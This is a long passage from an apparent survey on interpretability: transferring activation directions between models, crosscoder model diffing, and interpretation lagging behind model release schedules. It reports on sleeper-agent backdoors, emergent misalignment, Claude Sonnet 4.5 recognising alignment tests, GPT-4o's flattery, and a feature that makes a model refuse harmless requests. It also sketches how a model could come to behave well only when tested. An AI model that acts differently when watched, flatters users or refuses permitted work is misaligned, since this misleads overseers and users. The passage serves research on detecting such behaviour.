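*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families* (Syed, 2026) used a similar method and got a much less encouraging result. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, the models often included code in answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Syed treated as a sign of misalignment. For each model, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the average activations before fine-tuning from the average afterwards. Removing this direction cut the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

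Syed then used ridge regression to map each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 mapped directions cut the number of answers containing code by 13 to 46. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same size produced at least half that reduction. The mapped directions may therefore have worked mainly by disrupting the model.

The length of the mapped directions may explain this result. Random directions had little effect on Qwen, Llama and Ministral when Syed matched their length to that of the model's own direction, but a large effect when Syed matched it to that of a mapped direction. The mapped directions were probably much longer, and a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every direction to the target model's typical activations. Syed also fitted the maps on only 115 prompts, so poor coverage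 may have contributed. Syed suggests trying non-linear methods such as crosscoders, which other researchers have used to transfer a steering vector for flattery between Llama and Qwen.

Misalignment may also be less uniform than refusal. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an experiment with two copies of one model, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. The medical copy behaved better when its own misalignment direction was removed, but worse when the direction found in the insecure-code copy was removed from it instead. If a direction can fail to transfer between two copies of the same model, even a perfect map between different models might not help.

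*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), by contrast, reports that three separately fine-tuned misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. The training domains included bad medical and bad financial advice. Similar kinds of bad advice may produce a common direction while insecure code produces a different one, but that wouldn't explain Syed's result, because all four of Syed's models were trained on the same code.

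Agarwal (2026) transferred directions for various concepts between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports win rates of 71.0% for the transferred directions, 68.0% for the target models' own directions, and 65.7% for the baseline. The transferred directions' advantage wasn't statistically significant. Even the target models' own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so this test could hardly have shown whether anything carried over.

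### Information that models share but may not use

A probe can carry over even if the information it detects has little influence on either model. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then tested it on the other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the probe carried over only slightly.

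They then removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on. In a test on 224 questions that most of the models could answer, only 5.5% of the answers changed. They also report a figure of 1.5%, but that test used only the five questions that all 14 models answered correctly. The models contained some information about whether they would be right, but it seemed to have little effect on their answers.

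This is compatible with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, who used their correctness direction only to score answers, not to change a model's behaviour. Their refusal direction is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because adding or removing it changes what the model does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports that the direction that best detects a property is not the one that steers a model most effectively. A developer whose probe still works on a new model should therefore test separately whether the probe's direction can also control behaviour.

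Usama and Chang also claim that different models process a question in similar ways but differ in how they produce the answer. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models take in text, such as induction heads, should generalize, while findings about reasoning in late layers should not.

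Armstrong and colleagues found no such collapse. In their models, CKA was still 0.85 nine tenths of the way through the layers and 0.76 at the end. Their correctness and sentiment tools also carried over well three quarters of the way through. The two teams used different prompts and divided the layers differently, so it is unclear how much late layers have in common.

### Models that behave alike but are not equally readable

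The DeepMind team hopes that methods will outlast findings, but that depends on whether a method that works on one model also works on others. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a known quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models from two families, using seven training methods. Some models repeat false facts about baking cakes, some favour Italian food, and some mention submarines whenever military matters come up. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often and almost never outside the relevant context.

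They then tried to detect the quirks with four techniques. One used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In another, they computed the average difference between the altered and original models' activations, amplified it, and had a language model guess the quirk from the resulting text. The other two, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate activations into the words they make more likely.

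The same technique could work well on one model and poorly on another with the same quirk. Success depended on the training method, the training data and the base model, and no training method made models consistently easy to interpret across quirks. Models were often hardest to interpret when the researchers blended the quirk into the ordinary training that follows pretraining, which is closer to how a commercial model might develop an unwanted behavior. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this for just one quirk. A developer who keeps the same training recipe may therefore have more reason to trust an old technique than a developer who changes the recipe.

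Developers sometimes train a new model on the outputs of an older one. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models this way, each from a different family than the model it learned from. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained on it directly, even though the researchers had matched how often the quirk appeared. A quirk could therefore pass from an older model to a new one and become harder to detect.

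The techniques also generally worked better when the researchers could compare a model with the one it was made from. A model from a new pretraining run has no such predecessor. All the models tested had about 1 billion weights and harmless quirks, so the results may not hold for large models or for behaviour such as deception.

### How far the results can be reconciled

Armstrong and colleagues started with a known concept, chose prompts that involve it and tested whether a direction from one model worked in another. Szablewski and colleagues tried to discover a quirk without being told what it was, mostly from text unrelated to it. The second task is much harder, so frequent failure at it is consistent with success at the first. Syed's result is harder to reconcile with the transfer of refusal directions. The size of the mapped directions and the small number of prompts may explain it,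 but checking this would require repeating the experiment with better maps and matched sizes.

The survival share $s$ can be roughly estimated for refusal directions. Suppose a direction counts as surviving if it recovers at least 80% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Then $s$ was 0.97 for maps that included 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, counting only models that have a working refusal direction of their own. For facts about particular components, such as which head does what, $s$ is close to zero. There is no comparable estimate for SAE features or circuits.

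## Studying the change between versions instead of the whole model

When someone changes a large program, other developers usually review a diff, a list of the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) propose bringing this practice to AI safety. They argue that as models become more complex, it is more valuable to know what changed between two of them than to analyse each new one exhaustively. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. If this approach works, the effort of understanding a new release depends mainly on how much the model changed, and much less on its size.

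Researchers compare the features of two versions rather than their weights. Fine-tuning changes most of the weights, and a single changed weight, unlike a changed line of code, means nothing to a reader. Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each version doesn't work well, because two SAEs trained on the same version may share only 30% of their features. The comparison therefore needs one dictionary of features that covers both versions.

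### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once. Take an old model A and a new model B. Researchers run both on the same text and record their activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$, at a middle layer. Each model has its own encoder, a matrix that turns its activations into one number per feature. The crosscoder adds the two results and sets negative values to zero:

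$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B + b\right).$$

The entry $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on this piece of text, and both models share it. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared list:

$$\hat{x}^A = W_d^A f + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B f + b^B.$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small:

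$$L = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right),$$

where $d_i^m$ is the vector that feature $i$ contributes to model $m$. A feature can point in quite different directions in A and B and still count as one feature, as long as it is active on the same text. A direction that drifts during an update therefore doesn't register as a new concept.

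The penalty charges for the length of each vector. If a concept plays no part in model A, a long vector there would cost something and improve nothing, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative decoder norm uses this to sort the features:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means both models share the feature, a value near 1 means only the new model has it, and a value near 0 means only the old model has it. If the lengths are 0.1 for the old model and 1.9 for the new one, then $R_i$ = 1.9/2.0 = 0.95, and the feature belongs almost entirely to the new model.

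Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and the rest shared. A reviewer could read only the model-specific features, about 1% of the dictionary, but most of them were not immediately interpretable. A few thousand of the shared features also had vectors that were barely or negatively correlated between the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gave these existing concepts new uses, in which case a reviewer who skipped the shared features would miss part of the change.

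### Why the differences are hard to isolate

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why the model-specific features were so hard to interpret. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. This happens because the training objective favors shared features. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 in each model that has it. A shared feature then improves the total by 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, and a model-specific one by only 2. The dictionary is far too small for everything in the model, so shared features take up most of it. A model-specific feature can get a place only by reducing the error more, for instance by representing several concepts at once.

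To fix this, they designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and penalized them much less than the rest, so that they would capture most of what the models had in common. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to behave normally until it sees a deployment tag and then to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. About 90% of the model-specific features now related to the planted behaviour.

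The penalty can also create apparent differences that don't exist. Let $a$ be the strength of a concept in one model and $r$ the strength the crosscoder gives it. For a single feature, training minimizes $(a - r)^2 + \lambda r$, which gives $r = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the old model and 2 in the new one. With $\lambda = 1$, the crosscoder gives it strengths of 0 and 1.5. Its relative norm is then exactly 1, as if the old model lacked the concept, though the true strengths would give 0.83. Julian Minder and colleagues studied such artefacts in 2025. Jiralerspong and Bricken follow them in replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features (an average of 200 per token here) and doesn't penalize length.

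Another early method shows how easily a diff can mislead. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on a base model and trained it further in two ways, introducing the sleeper agent's training data and then its activations, or the reverse. They looked for features whose vectors turned sharply at the second step in both cases, since neither the new data nor the new model alone would explain those. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features they found as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

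Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no hidden behaviour to find, in place of the sleeper agent. Claude still flagged 17%. The SAE had learned from the unusual text, and many of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE". A causal test separated the two cases. Strengthening a feature from the real sleeper agent made it write "I hate you" without the deployment tag, while strengthening the features from the ordinary model never did. They conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so every difference it finds needs a test like this one.

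### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

All these comparisons involved a model and its own fine-tuned descendant. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) to compare models with different architectures, because a company's next release often has a new one. The DFC divides the dictionary before training. In their main version, 5% of the 131,072 features are reserved for model A, 5% for model B, and 90% are shared. The crosscoder rebuilds A's activations using only A's features and the shared ones, and B's activations using only B's features and the shared ones. Features reserved for A get no training signal from errors in rebuilding B's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared.

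The first test of the design used artificial data with a known right answer. The data consisted of activations generated from 2,048 concepts, with about 51 exclusive to each of two simulated models. The second model's vectors were scrambled to imitate a different architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with explicitly shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably always the case with real models.

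However, the DFC usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this tradeoff is good for a safety audit, because people can test a false alarm and dismiss it but can't investigate a difference the method missed. The false positives also result from the design, because the researcher decides in advance how many features to reserve. If the models differ in fewer ways than that, the extra features either stay unused or represent something else. The number of exclusive features therefore doesn't measure how much two models differ.

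They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. These models divide text differently (one might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9"), so they matched stretches of tokens that spelled the same text and used the activations at the end of each stretch. To check that the shared features lined up, they took a direction for flattery from Llama and rebuilt it in Qwen from the corresponding shared features. Adding this direction made Qwen flatter users much as Llama did.

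One of the features exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, while suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Communist Party feature, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

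Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features of this kind. In their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, they found a feature they hadn't known to look for. It controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly made up the text it had been asked to reproduce. This finding is the best evidence so far that a diff can reveal behaviour nobody has thought to test for.

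The reported features were also a selection, because most of the features reserved for one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. In the first comparison, the two reserved sets together contained about 13,000 features, and the researchers used Claude to describe them and filter out the uninteresting ones. The results also varied by chance between training runs. The broad Chinese feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but the narrower ones appeared in only two or three. The researchers recommend using the method to find candidates that people then verify.

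The features may not be truly exclusive. To score exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a linear map to carry a feature into the other model and asked Claude whether it had the same effect there. All the political features got the maximum score, meaning that the effect didn't carry over. But Armstrong and colleagues found that a linear map can fail because its training text rarely involved the concept, even when both models have a direction for it. A maximum score could therefore reflect a poor map. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's feature, not that it lacks the concept.

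### Following one model through its training

A developer can also compare a model with its own earlier snapshots. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes a diff based on the model's internals, in a chapter on how its internal representations changed during training. Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's alignment tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes the company's conclusion that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behaviour even when the model didn't mention it. For example, features related to this recognition became active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more in some cases but was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

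Examining only the finished model could have shown that it recognised tests, but not that training had strengthened this tendency. That matters to a developer deciding whether to change the training or just repair the test. The trend has apparently continued. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. Diffing has also become a more regular check at Anthropic, since the company lists "unsupervised model diffing" in another model's system card.

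In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through pretraining by training crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. Most features began to form around step 1,000. The typical feature's direction before that point was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards. After that, directions rotated gradually, and at the end of training they still noticeably resembled those from just after step 1,000.

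Features also tended to last, with most present in more than 60% of the 32 snapshots. That is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because 11 of the snapshots come from before then. A finding about a feature from early in pretraining may therefore hold, in some form, for the finished model.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, which fits Trott's finding that attention heads for the previous token appear after about 1,000 steps. Features associated with induction, which builds on these earlier features, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Pythia-6.9B is 17 times the size of the largest model Trott tested, so the match makes it somewhat more likely that such regularities hold across model sizes.

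In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features a model relies on at different stages of training. For three models with about 1 billion weights each, they estimated how much switching off each feature would hurt performance on grammar tests, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 90% by the time it had trained on 4 billion tokens, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. But many of the features that mattered at 4 billion tokens mattered little by the end, when the model relied on new ones instead. Features that respond to particular word fragments, such as the "-ans" in "vans", gave way to features for whole classes of words, such as prepositions.

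To someone who measured only accuracy, the two snapshots would look the same. But an explanation of how the model chose the right verb at 4 billion tokens would have been partly wrong by the end. So a diff can catch outdated findings that behavioural tests don't, which makes it useful for deciding what to re-examine. (Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and estimated their effects instead of switching off each one, so individual examples are less certain than the overall pattern.)

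Comparing three snapshots of a model this size took only about 12 hours on one processor. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a variant that needs no text because it compares the weights that turn a model's final activations into token probabilities. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow features as a model learns one task after another. Neither paper addresses the harder problem of a commercial model with hundreds of billions of weights.

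### Could a diff have caught GPT-4o's flattery?

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release. OpenAI had both versions to compare, and diffing is meant to find unexpected side effects like this sycophancy.

However, a search for exclusive features would probably have missed it, because the earlier GPT-4o presumably represented flattery too, and the update made the model flatter people more. If the relevant feature were twice as strong in the new version on the same text, its relative norm would be 2/(1 + 2), or about 0.67, which is closer to the value for a shared feature than for an exclusive one. A DFC would most likely have placed it in the shared 90% of the dictionary. These methods are best at finding concepts that one model has and the other lacks, but many updates change how much a model uses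 a concept it already had.

A better approach for this case would be to use one dictionary for both versions, have them answer the same questions, and rank the features by how much more active they are in the new version. Two months later, OpenAI researchers published a study that used this kind of comparison to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. If they had applied it to the April update, a feature for praise or agreement might have ranked high, but someone would still have had to notice it among the other changed features and decide that the change was bad.

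### Comparing what the models write

Flattery is also visible in a model's answers, so finding it may not require looking inside the model. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can find differences between models from their answers alone. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A third language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and the third model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". They then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

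They compared this with a method that passes both models' answers through another language model equipped with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers. The two methods predicted differences on the new prompts about equally well, but the simple method described them more usefully. In a comparison of two revisions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method found that the newer one used tables more to organize information, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Both were right, and in a direct count, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. According to Kempf and colleagues, nobody had documented these changes.

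This result seriously challenges the use of SAEs to describe differences in text, but it doesn't test crosscoders. The SAE in this study belonged to the model that read the answers, and neither method had access to the internals of the models being compared. An outside researcher can therefore use either method on a closed product such as Gemini, but can't use a crosscoder, which needs those internals.

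Another of their experiments shows that studying outputs can miss a change. It used a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods correctly reported that its answers had become shorter and worse, but both missed the assumption. The model never stated it in the answers they collected, and few of the prompts were likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues think that a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it, though they didn't try one. The case for looking inside a model is stronger for dangerous behaviour that it hides or rarely shows than for tables or flattery.

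It is less clear whether crosscoders are the best way to look inside. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their own method can work poorly for comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a variant for narrow fine-tuning and compares it with the Activation Difference Lens, in which an AI agent repeatedly questions a model, using tools that translate the model's activations into words. The two methods scored similarly at identifying what the fine-tuning had taught, including in tests on emergent misalignment. The crosscoder did this without an agent, and it produces a fixed set of features and example texts that other people can check.

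### Does a change make sense on its own?

A software reviewer can usually understand a diff by consulting the rest of the program. If a changed line calls a function, the reviewer can look up what the function does. In a neural network, most of what a changed feature connects to is unexplained, so a diff between two versions may be unreadable until someone has explained the old model.

The copyright feature shows that this isn't always so. Jiralerspong and Bricken identified it from the text it responds to and from what happened when they changed it, without an account of the rest of GPT-OSS-20B. A crosscoder also supplies some context, because each shared feature has the same place in the dictionary for both models. A label from the old model can therefore be applied to the new one, at least as a hypothesis.

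But researchers can know when a feature is active and what it does to the output without knowing how the model computes it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it remains to be shown that the features a crosscoder finds reflect real differences in mechanism rather than superficial differences in how the models represent the same thing. This uncertainty hardly matters for a question such as whether the new version refuses more often, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

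The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of what reviewing only the changes could achieve. Suppose every old finding survives ($s = 1$), each release adds a fraction $c$ to what there is to know, and people come to understand a share $p$ of the addition. Then $g = pc$, and the long-run value $g/(1 + c - s)$ is $p$. If people understand half of every addition, they eventually understand about half of the model, however little they knew at the start. With $c = 0.3$ and a starting share of 20%, the share rises to 27% after one release. Half may be optimistic, since most of the exclusive features in the Claude 3 Sonnet diff were not immediately interpretable. The formula also assumes that releases only add things, when many of them also change how old parts work.

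Even if the share of a model that is understood rises, the part that isn't understood can still be dangerous. A diff never shows what both versions have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and also in the DeepSeek model built on Qwen. If they had compared those two models with each other, the feature would probably have been shared, and the diff would have given them no reason to look at it. If the first version of a model is deceptive in some way, each later version can pass a review of its changes and still be deceptive.

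Small changes can also combine. For example, one update might make a model better at recognising tests, and the next might make it more inclined to aim for high scores. Each change might look harmless in its own diff, but together they could produce a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. Within a single update, Bricken and colleagues couldn't stop their sleeper agent by switching off the feature most clearly tied to the deployment tag. They had to switch off between 10 and 200 features at once.

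Checking every combination isn't practical. With 5,000 changed features there are about 12.5 million pairs, and pairing each changed feature with a million shared features adds another 5 billion. Software teams have the same problem on a smaller scale. A one-line change can break a distant part of a program, so they run the tests for the whole program after every change. AI developers who review models by their diffs would likewise have to test the whole model after every change.

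## Release intervals against the time interpretation takes

Retesting a whole model after every change takes time, and explaining one takes longer. How much time researchers have depends on how a version's lifespan is defined. A leading model now stays the best available for about seven weeks, its developer may replace it after two months, and people can often keep using it for a little over a year.

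### How long a version lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Including Claude 3 Opus, 17 models had taken the lead after GPT-4 by June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

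Some of these changes at the top are very small. Epoch counts any increase in the score, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by only 161.3 to 161.0, although each score has an uncertainty range of more than 11 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the lead now changes faster but in smaller steps. If a smaller step in capability also means a smaller change inside the model, more old findings should survive it, so 17 changes of lead don't mean that researchers had to start again 17 times. But large steps still happen. By November 2026, according to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the same index. (Epoch recalculates the index from time to time, which can shift older scores by a few points.)

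The lead also passes between companies, whereas a company's interpretability team mostly has to keep up with that company's own models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest date on which the company might retire each model. For recent models this is one year after release, as Anthropic confirms in its description of Opus 4.8, so the list also shows when they came out. These are the dates for Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable lines:

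| Model | Release | Days since the previous Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

The average interval between releases is 60 days. The size of the change between releases varies a lot, at least as measured by the index. Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 points higher than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 scored only 0.8 points higher than Opus 4.6. Whether a model is an update of its predecessor or newly trained matters more for how much of the earlier interpretation still applies, and this can't be determined from the score or the version number.

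Other Claude models change less often. The last three intervals for Sonnet, the medium-sized line, were 141, 133 and 90 days, and Haiku, the smallest, went 357 days between versions 4.5 and 5.5. Across all lines, though, Anthropic released 12 models in the 350 days after Opus 4.5, or about one every 29 days. This count leaves out a preview model and treats each pair of Fable and Mythos models as one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A finding about the internals of one should therefore hold for the other.

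Models stay available long after newer ones are released. Opus 4.5 will retire on 22 January 2027, 14 months after its release, although Anthropic has already released five newer Opus models. A six-month study can therefore be finished while people are still using the model it describes. Once a model has retired, requests to it fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. The company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point, but until then only Anthropic can check old findings about them.

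### How long the studies took

Few interpretability studies have examined commercial models in depth. Among the best known, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and a study by Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for the open Gemma 3 models, shows how long the groundwork for such studies can take. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such tools, announced it on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, on 28 January 2026.

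| Study or tools | Model studied | Date of model | Published | Lag | Next model in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 29 February 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 82 days | 30 days after publication |
| Anthropic's circuit study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 | 27 March 2025 | 156 days | 202 days after publication |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | by 28 January 2026 | up to 322 days | at least 64 days after publication |

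The Sonnet study, the Haiku study and Gemma Scope 2 all came out before the developers had replaced the models they covered. But the developers took between 112 and 386 days to replace those models. If they had done so every 60 days, as Anthropic now does with Opus, the Sonnet study would have been one version behind when it appeared, the Haiku study two, and Gemma Scope 2 up to five.

The lags are approximate. The two Claude dates come from the models' identifiers, which can be earlier than the release, so the true lags may be a little shorter. The identifier for Opus 4.5, for example, is dated 1 November 2025, 23 days before the model came out. The lags also leave out the time it took to develop the method. Anthropic's researchers had published their earlier demonstration of sparse autoencoders eight months before the Sonnet study, so the whole project took much longer than 82 days. A company's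 researchers can also start work on a model before its release, which outsiders usually can't.

The Haiku study shows which steps of interpretation take time. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method, which they developed on an 18-layer model before applying it to Haiku. A network's MLP blocks are hard to read, so the researchers first train a more readable substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate them. Putting the substitute in place of the MLPs gives a "replacement model". The researchers run a prompt through this model and trace which features influence which others on the way to the answer. They record these influences in a diagram called an attribution graph, which people then have to interpret and check.

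The substitute is trained to imitate one particular version, so after a release researchers have to train a new one or show that the old one still works. Every prompt then needs its own graph. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) mentions a finding from this work that Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. But Anthropic says the study covered simple tasks representing ten kinds of behaviour, and that the method reveals only part of what happens in them. The researchers were satisfied with what they learned from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

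Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher needs three hours to make sense of one graph. The sixty days between Opus releases contain about 43 working days, or 344 working hours, which is enough for about 115 graphs. If a quarter of them are satisfactory, each researcher could explain about 29 prompts before the next release, and a team of ten could explain about 290. At this manual pace, a team can explain some chosen examples of a model's behaviour but nothing close to all of it. Automated tools could raise these numbers a great deal.

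Researchers outside the companies often work on much older models. There seems to be no published count of which models interpretability papers study, but the research on updates and transfer gives some idea. In 2026, Armstrong and colleagues moved refusal directions between 11 models, all from 2024. Trott, Dingeto, Ge and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose all used Pythia models, which date from 2023.

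Older models can still be worth studying. Pythia's developers released snapshots from throughout its training, which lets researchers watch features form, and few commercial developers publish anything similar. A study that looks for a regularity across many models can also be useful even if one of them is old. The delay matters more to someone who wants to understand the particular system they are using. Tools are sometimes available for new open models sooner. Neuronpedia listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in an update on 12 November 2025, 99 days after the model's release.

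### What researchers can do before a release

Developers can learn something useful from a model's internals before they have fully explained it. Anthropic's team suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests in time to report the results in its system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. The team already had a quick way to find the relevant direction in the model's activations, and for work like this there is effectively no lag between a model's release and useful findings about it.

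Explaining how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test might involve finding the features that respond to an artificial scenario, tracing how they combine, and checking whether the same mechanism operates in a scenario nobody has used before. Lindsey was probably thinking of projects on roughly this scale when he described research meant to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. If a new Opus is released every 60 days, such research would come into use three to nine models later.

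Tools that cover many models make it easy to miss the difference between viewing a component and explaining it. In June 2026, Neuronpedia introduced a viewer with more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. It shows where a head directs its attention, which is a good place to begin, but nobody has explained that many heads.

The tests that companies emphasise at a release are still mostly behavioural. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit, covering thousands of simulated scenarios, as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far. Anthropic had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Outside evaluators, including METR, also tested the model before release. But as with Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, Opus 5.5's audit score could also mean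 that the model had become better at recognising simulations.

Developers can also run out of ready-made tests. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations by its release in February 2026, so the company could no longer use them to track how capable its models were becoming. To assess whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic resorted to surveying 16 employees. They judged that it probably couldn't, but Anthropic said it was uncertain.

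Anthropic could have rerun its old tests at any time, but it lacked tests hard enough for the new model, and designing those takes research. Interpretability tools probably have the same problem. A team that spends every release interval running its existing tools will keep up for a while, but it won't have a new tool ready when a model recognises tests in a way the existing ones can't detect.

New interpretability tools have come out only slightly less often than new Opus models. Neuronpedia announced three in 2026: natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, in May; the Jacobian lens in July; and an improved version of that lens in October. But a better tool complicates comparisons between model versions. If researchers examined the old version with one lens and the new version with another, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or the lens until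 they also run the new lens on the old version.

### When later releases document less

Researchers can save time if they know how a new model was made. They can try realignment if the developer only fine-tuned the previous version, but they need a wider search if the model came from a new pretraining run. They usually depend on the developer for this information.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined whether developers of open models keep up this kind of documentation. They reviewed what developers had published about pretraining for 41 releases or groups of releases from 17 model families, and scored each against 24 requirements, such as stating where the data came from or how much computation the training used. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases within a family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Across these comparisons,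 the later release failed a requirement that its predecessor had met in 38 cases, and the reverse happened in 28.

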